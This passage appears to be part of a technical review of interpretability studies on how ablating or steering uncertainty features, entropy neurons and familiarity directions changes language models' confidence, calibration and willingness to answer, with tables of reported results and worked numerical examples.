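One of the paper's controls suggests why ablation added so little information. The researchers replaced the model's answer with either the true answer or a plausible wrong one. The measured response was −8.50 for the true answer and −7.71 for the wrong one, so about nine tenths of the response came from replacing the model's answer with any reasonable alternative, and at most one tenth came from that alternative being true.

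The real difference may be even smaller. The researchers chose these cases because confidence fell sharply when they inserted the true answer, and choosing cases this way tends to exaggerate the true answer's effect.

The components may therefore respond to whether the answer is the one the model would give. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related bias in six open models, which gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. That experiment changed only the answer's apparent source, so it is not the same test. It does suggest a simpler remedy than ablation, because presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence score significantly reduced overconfidence.

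### What to expect from removing uncertainty features

Mean ablation removes the differences between questions that the chosen components carry, so the model can end up reporting nearly the same score for every question. Llama's scores on PopQA seem to have settled near 20%, close to its accuracy. If they had settled at 90%, ECE would have been about 0.70.

Removing uncertainty features should push scores towards the top of the scale. It could therefore destroy as much information as removing the inflating components does, but make ECE much worse instead of better. If a model already rates nearly everything at 95%, both measures may change little.

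*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) comes closer to testing an uncertainty feature directly. It steered Llama-3.3-70B along a direction that represents ambiguity and, for comparison, along a sentiment direction and 20 random directions. Steering had little effect on calibration, and most of the effect it did have was on stated confidence. The ambiguity direction beat most of the random ones in some settings, but not consistently across question sets and ways of asking for confidence.

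Training with random directions also improved calibration over the original model, although training with the ambiguity direction consistently gave lower calibration error. An experiment on uncertainty features should therefore include random directions of the same size.

### Changing only the suspect scores

Applying the same intervention to every answer lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, made the intervention depend on an internal estimate of whether the answer was wrong. They gave Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B maths problems and required each model to write its reasoning, then an answer, then "yes" or "no" for whether it was confident. Qwen answered "yes" 97.5% of the time.

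A fixed span of six tokens separates the answer from the "yes" or "no". At one or more of these tokens, a probe on a middle layer estimates the probability that a confident answer is wrong. The method then rescales the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers:

new output = (1 + (g − 1)s) × old output

Each head has its own learned multiplier, g. The value s is the probe's estimate if that is at least 0.5. Otherwise, s is zero and nothing changes. When s is 1 and g is 0, the formula is ordinary zero-ablation, so the method amounts to a partial ablation applied only to suspect answers. It can also amplify a head if g is above 1.

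The researchers trained the multipliers to reduce the preference for "yes" on wrong answers while keeping at least 70% of that preference on right ones. They measured confidence as the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

| Model | Intervention | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Right answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.219 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Uniform steering | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
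| Qwen3-4B | Conditional, last token | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Conditional, five earlier tokens | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Conditional, third token only | 0.227 | 0.382 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 0.263 | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | Conditional, last token | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Conditional, five earlier tokens | 0.236 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

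The two percentage columns count only answers that the model originally marked "yes". Platt scaling with a positive A keeps the order of the scores, so it could not have produced Qwen's rise in AUROC from 0.665 to 0.903.

The improvement also introduced some new errors. Qwen's near-constant "yes" and overconfidence of about 22 percentage points imply that about three quarters of its answers were right. Out of 100 answers, the last-token intervention would therefore change "yes" to "no" for about 18 wrong answers and about eight right ones.

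Intervening at the third token changed no answers from "yes" to "no" and raised ECE by less than one point, but AUROC fell from 0.665 to 0.382, which is worse than chance. Most of the probabilities of "yes" were probably so close to 1 that tiny changes could reorder them without affecting calibration. Much of the information in the ranking may have survived, because reversing the order would give an AUROC of 0.618, not far below the original.

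Interventions at the first two tokens had almost no effect on Qwen's yes-or-no replies until the researchers restricted what the later layers could read at the same token. When these layers could read only the problem, and not the model's reasoning or answer, intervening at the second token changed the reply to "no" for 80.6% of the confident wrong answers. The restriction alone did so for only 1.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that information from the rest of the text normally dilutes an early intervention. An ablation might have little effect for the same reason, even if the removed component carries a real confidence signal.

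Uniform steering may have produced a weak result because the direction was poorly estimated. Li and colleagues built the direction by comparing wrong answers marked "yes" with wrong answers marked "no", and Qwen marked only a few of its answers "no".

As in Miao and Ungar's calibration method, the information that improved the scores came from a probe trained with the correct answers. A system that can run the probe could also report its estimate directly, without changing the model. The experiment used only maths problems and yes-or-no confidence, so the method might work less well for questions of fact or for confidence given as a percentage.

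### Training the model to report a different score

Training can also connect internal information to the reported score, but it may change the model's answers. Cacioli tried such training on Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence on trivia was almost always near the maximum. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set each question's target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to give its most frequent answer followed by the target score.

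Cacioli's first, preregistered attempt failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most frequent answer was right. This removed most of the low-confidence examples, and the model learned to state high confidence on almost every question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

A second attempt with all 2,000 questions raised AUROC to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model, trained on the same answers with the target scores shuffled, reached 0.501, so the gain depended on matching the scores to the right questions. Cacioli had not planned this version in advance and describes the result as exploratory.

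The trained model used almost only two scores:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |

Cacioli did not report ECE, but his figures imply that it fell from about 0.4 to about 0.18. Reading 95% as 77% and 5% as 22% would correct the remaining error and give a Brier score of about 0.175, compared with 0.25 for a constant score. By contrast, Llama's ablated scores on PopQA had a far lower ECE but almost no advantage over a constant score.

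Training also lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 57.2% to 49.7%. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, measured accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. The model's answer format also changed, which probably explains more of such a large accuracy gain after trivia training than new knowledge does. The trained model was therefore rating a different set of answers from the original. Cacioli proposes training the model to repeat the original model's answer word for word and add only a new confidence score, which would separate changes in confidence from changes in the answers.

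## Does ablation make the model answer questions it would have declined?

Suppressing uncertainty features can make a language model answer questions it would otherwise have declined. The clearest cases are questions about obscure or invented people, where a model that usually declines starts making up facts. This does not necessarily mean the model has become more confident, because suppression may instead have lowered the confidence threshold for answering.

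### Confidence and the rule for answering

Whether a model abstains depends on its confidence and on a rule for how much confidence is enough. One way to write this is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T) / τ))

Here C is the model's confidence in its best answer, T is the confidence threshold at which it abstains half the time, and τ sets how gradually it shifts between abstaining and answering around that threshold.

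The abstention rate alone can't show whether an intervention raised a model's confidence or lowered its threshold for answering. Suppose a model is 60% confident that Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu, its threshold is 70%, and τ is 10 percentage points. It abstains 73% of the time. Raising its confidence to 80% reduces this to 27%, and so does lowering its threshold to 50%. If the model is right on 60% of such questions, the first intervention makes it overconfident by 20 points, while the second leaves its confidence accurate but makes it answer at a higher risk of error.

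### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that show whether a model recognises a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each sparse-autoencoder feature:

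separation = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

They compared features by their lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the one with the highest as the unknown-entity feature. They chose a known-entity feature in the same way. The unknown-entity feature responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and the known-entity feature responded to "LeBron James".

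The researchers found these features in the base model, which only continues text, and tested them in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. On 100 questions about unknown entities, boosting the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Boosting the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. But in one example, it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown.

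They also ran a true ablation. They changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity feature's direction d, which has length 1:

new output = output − (output · d) d

Ablation sharply reduced refusals in Gemma 2 2B. It also reduced them in Llama 3.1 8B, although boosting the known-entity feature in that model did not. The test counted refusals but did not score the new answers. Most of those answers were probably wrong, because the model had failed every factual test about the entities in the questions.

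The unknown-entity feature may also affect recall. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a named entity, and boosting the feature made them attend less to the name. Removing the feature might therefore help the model retrieve a fact as well as make it more likely to answer.

### When declining is the default

Certainty seemed to be Qwen3-4B's default in the stories about hidden objects, but uncertainty may be the default for questions about named people. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) used transcoder features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him.

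A group of "can't answer" features pushed the model towards this reply. Features that respond to almost any user's question activate this group, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. With a famous name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". The researchers tested this account by changing the features:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
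|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Boost "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Boost "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Boost "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

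Without any intervention, the model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name, even though it didn't know the answer. Ablating the "can't answer" features could cause the same kind of error, since it would remove the refusal without supplying the missing fact. When the researchers took the model out of its assistant role and had it complete a sentence about Batkin's sport, it guessed pickleball.

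These are case studies of single prompts, and the interventions were strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. An informal replication in Gemma 2 2B, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%. However, the replication boosted features specific to Jordan, so it supplied an answer as well as a signal that the name was familiar.

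### Later tests on names

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found a much larger effect in the newer Gemma 4 12B. Brzezinka asked the model questions in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and computed a familiarity direction from the difference between the model's average activity on the well-known names and on the unfamiliar ones.

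Without steering, the model declined 73% of the questions about unfamiliar athletes. Steering towards familiarity reduced this to 0%, and the model fluently invented biographies instead. Steering the other way raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering in random directions by the same amount produced no refusals and often garbled the text. Brzezinka steered at every token and tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it, so the effect might be smaller on new names.

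A second direction, from a later layer, distinguished unfamiliar names the model declined from those it answered. Pushing against this refusal direction cut refusals for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but pushing towards it did not change refusals for well-known ones. The two directions were only weakly related, with a cosine similarity of −0.14. The first could roughly represent how familiar a name is, and the second how the model acts on that familiarity.

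A model can also distinguish real names from invented ones internally without ever declining to answer. The other three families in the study, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, never declined, but probes on the largest model of each separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. Ablating an uncertainty feature can't reduce refusals in a model that never refuses, even if the ablation makes the model's internal confidence less accurate. Gemma's refusals also depended on the subject, as it declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities.

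Features that detect unfamiliar names don't always control refusal. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated invented names from real ones but barely changed the model's behaviour. The direction that did control refusal was a weak detector. The two directions had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20 in all four models tested. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one kind of refusal from 13% to 60%. The effect of steering also varies by subject. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), steering 16 models reduced made-up answers by an average of 13 percentage points on unanswerable maths questions, but by only 0.4 points on factual questions.

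### Removing a feature at its normal strength

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated Ferrando and colleagues' steering in Gemma 2 2B. Boosting the unknown-entity feature raised abstention on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But when they set the feature near the top of its normal range at the last token of the name, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Raising it at the same token to the much higher value that steering reaches increased abstention by 12 points.

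In their closest test to an ablation, they replaced a feature's value on an unknown name with its value on a matched known name. The table compares the effect with the normal difference in abstention between unknown and known names.

| Model | What they replaced | Normal gap | Fall in abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown-entity feature | 27.7 points | about 2 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | Known-entity feature | 27.7 points | about 5 points |
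| Gemma 2 2B | Average known–unknown direction | 27.7 points | about 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average known–unknown direction | 44.8 points | about 3 points |

The drops for the two single features were small enough to be due to chance. In Gemma, the direction that captures the average difference between known and unknown names had a much larger effect than either feature.

These effects may be smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues found because Che and Li changed only one layer and one token, while Ferrando and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token. In a separate test on refusals to follow instructions, Che and Li found that zeroing a refusal direction in one place lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. A model may keep declining after a local ablation because the same information is still available elsewhere in the model.

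Che and Li also tested whether the known-entity feature helps recall. Gemma answered questions more accurately when the prompt used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the model's whole state at the name from the common-name prompt to the alias prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity feature lowered it by 0.2 points. At normal strength, this feature doesn't seem to help the model find the fact, even though strong steering changes where the model attends.

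Che and Li also cite a replication in Qwen by Vicentino (2026), in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration and ablating several features made the model hallucinate more.

### Steering a choice between answering and abstaining

Multiple-choice questions allow a more precise analysis, because researchers can read the probabilities of answering and abstaining directly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B) 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The study had four phases:

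1. The models had to choose one of the four answers, which gave a measure of confidence before abstention was possible.
2. The researchers added a fifth option, to abstain.
3. They steered Gemma while it chose among the five options.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, and varied it from 0% to 100%.

Confidence in the first phase predicted GPT-4o's abstention in the second much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The fitted threshold for abstaining was 77% for GPT-4o and 38% for Gemma, and abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models. Stated confidence, collected in a separate prompt, also helped predict when each model would abstain, even though it predicted accuracy less well than answer probability did.

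Instructions could change when the models abstained, but the models did not follow them exactly. When the prompt set a confidence threshold of only 46%, GPT-4o still abstained about half the time at 80% confidence. Gemma largely ignored the original instruction, so the researchers used the most effective of 20 paraphrases. Rewording the prompt can therefore greatly change how often a model abstains, without any ablation.

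In the steering experiment, the researchers added or subtracted a direction at the last token before Gemma's answer. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The two steered rates are averages over layers 30 to 40. As the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

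### Why accuracy falls as coverage rises

A model that answers more questions will usually be less accurate on them, because the added questions are ones where its confidence is lower. In the earlier example, a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident on 50 questions and 30% confident on another 50. With a threshold of 50%, it answers only the first group and gets 90% right. With a threshold of zero, it answers all 100 and gets 60% right. Its accuracy on answered questions falls by 30 percentage points, but its knowledge is unchanged and it is still perfectly calibrated.

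If an intervention instead raised the model's confidence to 90% on all 100 questions and left the threshold at 50%, coverage and accuracy would change in exactly the same way, but the model would be overconfident by 30 points.

Gemma's results seem to come mostly from answering harder questions. From one extreme to the other, coverage rose by 59.5 percentage points, and correct answers rose from 19.8% to 49.9% of all questions. About 51% of the added answers were therefore correct, compared with 25% expected by chance, so Gemma had been declining many questions it could answer or guess well.

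In the first phase, Gemma had to answer every question and got 55.1% right. If its knowledge is intact and it abstains on the questions it is least likely to get right, its accuracy should fall toward 55.1% as coverage approaches 100%, but not below it. The steered model's accuracy was slightly lower, at 53.7%. However, the steering experiment used only 500 of the 1,000 questions, and a random half could easily differ from the full set by 1.4 points, so any damage to Gemma's answers was probably small.

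GPT-4o showed a similar trade-off when only the instructions changed. Its accuracy on answered questions rose by about 1.1 points for every 10-point rise in the threshold.

Researchers could separate these explanations by making both the original and altered models answer every question. Lower accuracy in the altered model would mean that the intervention had damaged its answers. If accuracy held steady, they could compare it with the model's confidence to see whether the model had become overconfident.

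Researchers could also rank the questions by confidence and plot accuracy against coverage. If the intervention changed only the threshold for answering, the altered model would move along the original curve. If it made confidence a worse guide to which answers are right, the curve would drop. Like AUROC, the curve would not change if confidence rose uniformly.

The harm done by the extra answers depends on what the model knows. *HACK* (2025) divides hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge, and finds that steering can correct the errors only when the model has that knowledge. The model knows nothing about invented athletes, so almost every extra answer about them is wrong. Gemma's extra multiple-choice answers were right about half the time. They would average about zero if a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost one, and about minus half a point if a wrong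 one lost two.

### Did steering change confidence or willingness to answer?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the steering effect came from each route. This method tests whether an intervention changes an intermediate quantity, called a mediator, and whether that quantity then predicts the outcome. They used two mediators:

M₁ = change in the best answer's probability − change in the abstain option's probability

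M₂ = change in the chance of abstaining at a given answer probability

M₁ represents a shift in confidence, and M₂ represents a change in the rule. To calculate M₂, the researchers fitted one curve for abstention without steering and another with it, and took the difference between them at each question's answer probability. They then estimated the effect of steering strength X on each mediator (a) and the effect of each mediator on abstention (b):

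M₁ = a₁X and M₂ = a₂X

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

The product a × b is the effect that passes through a mediator, and c′ is the effect that passes through neither. Comparing each with the total effect of steering, −0.82, gives these results:

| Route | a | b | Effect | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted probabilities | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Changed rule | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |
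| Neither | – | – | −0.32 | about 39% |

The shares add up to about 132% because effects measured in log-odds don't add up exactly when a regression includes more predictors. For the same reason, subtracting the first two shares, which total 93.3%, from 100% doesn't show how much of the effect is unexplained.

The analysis assumes that nothing else influences both the mediators and abstention. When the researchers compared each question with itself, with and without steering, and also controlled for difficulty, the share for shifted probabilities rose slightly, to 71.0%. The analysis also assumes that the probabilities shift first and that this shift causes the model to abstain or answer. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstain option was more probable than every answer. M₁ measures the change in that same comparison, so it is too close to the outcome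 to provide a strong test of this second assumption.

A change in willingness to answer would therefore count as a shift in confidence, even if nothing else changed. Suppose the abstain option has a probability of 40%, Port Vila has 35%, and the other three answers share 25%. The model abstains. An intervention then halves the weight of the abstain option without changing the weights of the answers. After the probabilities are rescaled to total 100%, abstaining has 25% and Port Vila has about 44%, so the model answers, and M₁ rises by about 0.24. But Port Vila still has 58% of the probability assigned to the four answers, so the model's confidence in it relative to the other answers hasn't changed.

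The steering direction has the same ambiguity, because it captures confidence in the answer and reluctance to abstain together. The researchers built it from 25 questions with a large margin between the best answer and the abstain option and 25 with a small margin, subtracting one group's activity from the other's. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. But the best answer averaged 64% in the large-margin group and 29% in the small-margin group, while the abstain option averaged 12% and 27%.

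A better test would build the direction from the first phase, when the model could not abstain, and apply it in the second. Researchers could also apply the existing direction when there are only four options. Steering should then concentrate more probability on the best answer if the direction represents confidence, but leave the four probabilities unchanged if it represents only willingness to answer.

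## Does ablation distort the probabilities the model gives its answers?

Ablation can make a model's answer probabilities far too high while barely changing its accuracy. The simplest way is by scaling up all the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, by the same factor. If four options have logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the top answer gets a probability of 61%. If an ablation doubles the logits to 4, 2, 0 and 0, the same answer gets 85%. A model that is right on 61% of such questions would be calibrated before the ablation and overconfident by 24 percentage points after it.

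Some neurons in language models rescale logits in almost exactly this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they do it and what happens when they are removed.

### How entropy neurons lower confidence

A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the last layer. After this layer, the model only normalises the residual stream and uses an output matrix (the unembedding) to convert it into one logit per token.

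Earlier researchers had noticed a few last-layer neurons in GPT-2, which they called entropy neurons. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but they seem to shift every logit by nearly the same amount, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Training penalises large weights, so the neurons were probably doing something useful in some other way.

Entropy neurons affect the logits through normalisation. GPT-2 Small's output matrix converts 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in its input have almost no effect on them. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions, so they add length to the residual stream without favouring any token. LayerNorm, the normalisation step, then subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which is proportional to the length of the centred vector, so the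 added length makes every logit smaller.

Suppose the part of the vector that the output matrix can read has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds 5.2 at right angles to it. The total length is then √(3² + 5.2²), or about 6, and dividing by it shrinks the readable part to 0.5. Without the neuron, the readable part would have length 1 after the division. Zeroing the neuron therefore doubles every logit, which raises the top answer's probability from 61% to 85% in the example above.

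To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the model's loss changed. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then repeated the ablation with the divisor in LayerNorm frozen at its original value, which blocks the route through normalisation:

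share through normalisation = 1 − (change with divisor frozen / ordinary change)

Freezing the divisor made little difference to the effect of ablating 100 random neurons. For entropy neurons, about 80% of the effect came through the divisor in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models. The rest is a direct effect on particular logits, which could change the model's answer as well as its confidence.

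### What the model loses without them

Stolfo and colleagues capped the activity of one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small at its average. The loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose sharply where it was confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

The four-option example shows why the two effects are unequal. Doubling the logits lowers the loss from 0.49 to 0.16 when the top answer is right, but raises it from 2.49 to 4.16 when one of the two least likely answers is right. If each option is right as often as its original probability implies, the average loss rises by 0.22.

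The neuron had its largest effect in repeated text. The researchers showed the model two copies of each 100-token passage, so that it could predict the second with great confidence. Capping the neuron at its average from the first copy reduced entropy on the second by up to 70%. The reduction was up to 20% on phrases that naturally recur in web text. The neuron therefore helps prevent the model from copying too confidently, for example when "Mr. Smith" appears early in a document and the next "Mr." is someone else.

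An entropy neuron's activity depends on the text, so its effect is not exactly that of a single temperature setting. Suppose that, without the neuron, a model would produce logits of 4, 2, 0 and 0 on both easier and harder questions. On the easier questions the neuron is inactive, the top answer gets 85%, and the model is right 85% of the time. On the harder questions the neuron halves the logits, so the top answer gets 61%, which also matches the model's accuracy. After ablation, the top answer gets 85% on both kinds of question. The top answers themselves don't change, but their probabilities no longer indicate which are less reliable, and no single temperature can restore the difference.

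It is not yet known whether real entropy neurons carry this kind of information about factual questions. Stolfo and colleagues studied next-token prediction and used entropy as a proxy for confidence, but did not compute calibration error.

### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered neurons that change confidence by a different route. A model that has no idea what comes next can fall back on how common each token is in general. Token frequency neurons move the model's output towards or away from that fallback by changing each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency:

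new logit = old logit + c × (log frequency − average log frequency)

The sign of c can be surprising. In Pythia 410M, one such neuron lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This brings the output closer to the true frequencies because the model overpredicts common tokens on average. On repeated text, however, resetting this neuron and two others raised entropy, so a neuron that adds uncertainty in one context can reduce it in another.

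Ablating a token frequency neuron can change the answer, because the neuron shifts some tokens' logits more than others. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Vanuatu, and the logit for "Lugan" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "Port". Suppose also that a token frequency neuron lowers the logit for "Port" by 1 relative to "Lugan". Without the neuron, "Port" leads by 0.5. The answer is now right, but only because "Port" is a much more common token than "Lugan". The effect is probably smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the competing tokens are single letters.

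### A direct measurement of calibration

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, disabled entropy neurons while removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. They replaced LayerNorm's variable divisor with a constant, one layer at a time, and trained the model a little further so it could adjust. With a constant divisor, the length that entropy neurons add to the residual stream no longer shrinks the logits. Ablating the three main entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

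The altered model was more confident and less well calibrated. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original ECE as 0.0019, but the correct figure is almost certainly 0.019, because its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. If so, ECE nearly doubled from a very low starting point.

Entropy neurons probably account for only part of the increase in overconfidence. Removing LayerNorm from every layer alters much more than three neurons, and Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for entropy neurons to explain alone. The further training also weakened the neurons, even in a control model that kept LayerNorm.

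A model can also have a nearly normal median loss and still make rare but extreme errors. On one large text collection, the largest model without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL, had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Its mean loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, because three text samples contained combinations of characters that were not in its training data. The loss on some tokens in those samples reached several million, which means the model gave the correct token a probability of almost zero.

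The low starting error fits the theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which predicts good calibration in models trained only on the standard next-token loss. The theory doesn't predict this for models trained with reinforcement learning, although it doesn't rule it out. Ablation is even further from the theory's conditions, because it changes the network after training and nothing then adjusts the remaining components to correct the model's confidence.

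### When the removed doubt was unhelpful, or the answer changes

Entropy neurons can also make correct answers look uncertain. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer from documents supplied with the question. Attention heads called induction heads copy text from the document, which supports correct answers and lowers entropy. But the same heads also activate entropy neurons, which raise entropy again.

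Kuleshova and colleagues replaced the activity of 30 entropy neurons with its average, and the entropy of the generated answers fell in all three models they tested. Doing the same to 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. If much of the drop in entropy occurred on right answers, the ablation may have improved discrimination between right and wrong answers, but the researchers did not measure this.

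Their own method discounted entropy whenever the induction heads were active, without changing the neurons. For questions answered from web documents, this raised the AUROC for detecting unsupported answers from 0.65 to 0.72 in Llama 2 7B and from 0.62 to 0.73 in Llama 2 13B. For summaries of news articles, the AUROC for Llama 2 7B stayed at 0.60. The gain on questions shows that raw entropy was misleading there, but the gain comes from extra information about the induction heads, so an ablation might not achieve it.

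Ablating entropy neurons can also change which source a model relies on. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on texts that contradict what the models learned in training. It reports that ablating entropy neurons shifted answers between the two sources far more than ablating most control neurons did, and concludes that entropy neurons restrain copying from the text. Rescaling alone keeps the top token the same, so these shifts must come from the neurons' direct effects on particular tokens or from random sampling of the output.

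### Confidence correction in the last few layers

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) looked for calibration mechanisms beyond individual neurons. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after each layer. This shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. They then scored the answers this gave to MMLU questions.

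In Phi-2, accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. Calibration error kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last three layers with little change in accuracy. Calibration error showed a similar late fall in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Joshi and colleagues call this late fall the confidence correction phase.

Stopping at layer 28 gives the same output as zeroing everything that layers 29 to 31 add to the residual stream. The logit lens results therefore also show the effect of ablating the last three layers, which is that Phi-2 stays about as accurate but becomes more overconfident. This ablation is very coarse, since those layers do many other things. The pattern was also clearest on MMLU. On smaller tests of grammar and common sense, accuracy was still improving in the late layers, so the researchers couldn't separate improvements in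 calibration from improvements in accuracy.

To find out whether one direction carries the correction, Joshi and colleagues averaged the changes that the last three layers make, after scaling each change to length 1:

c = (c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁) / 3

Adding a multiple of the direction c to Phi-2's residual stream lowered its calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction computed on humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But similar directions didn't consistently improve calibration in Mistral or either Llama model. Many models may make the late correction, but perhaps only Phi-2 has a single direction that controls it. Joshi and colleagues added the direction but didn't remove it, so the experiment doesn't show that Phi-2 depends on it.

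Another experiment was meant to test the role of the directions that the output matrix barely responds to, by removing the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the matrix's singular values. This removes its weak response to those directions. Accuracy hardly changed, and ECE rose or fell only slightly. The entropy neuron account predicts this result, so the result isn't evidence against it. Entropy neurons act through the divisor in LayerNorm, which the model computes before it applies the output matrix, so trimming the matrix doesn't block their effect.

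### Zeroing features that track uncertainty and error

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to a true ablation of uncertainty features. They gave 14,042 four-option MMLU questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the four answer probabilities. They labelled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest "uncertain", and left out the rest.

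They then tested whether each sparse-autoencoder feature was stronger when the model was uncertain, using only right answers, and whether it was stronger when the model was wrong, using only confident answers.

| Category | Stronger when uncertain | Stronger when wrong | Features in Llama | Features in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | Yes | No | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | No | Yes | 255 | 3,778 |
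| Confounded | Yes | Yes | 102 | 934 |

The categories depend partly on the cut-offs. When the researchers split the questions at the median instead, 90% of Llama's confounded features kept their label, but only 39% of its pure uncertainty features and 8% of its pure incorrectness features did.

They suppressed a feature by zeroing it at the last token of the prompt and leaving the rest of the residual stream unchanged, including the part the autoencoder can't reconstruct. They tested up to five features per layer in each category, one at a time, on half of the questions.

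Zeroing pure incorrectness features had almost no effect, even though these features were reliably stronger on wrong answers. Zeroing a single pure uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma. Both of these worst-case features were in late layers, close to the output, where a feature may carry information about the answer options as well as doubt. Patel and colleagues point out that "pure" means only that a feature passed one test and not the other.

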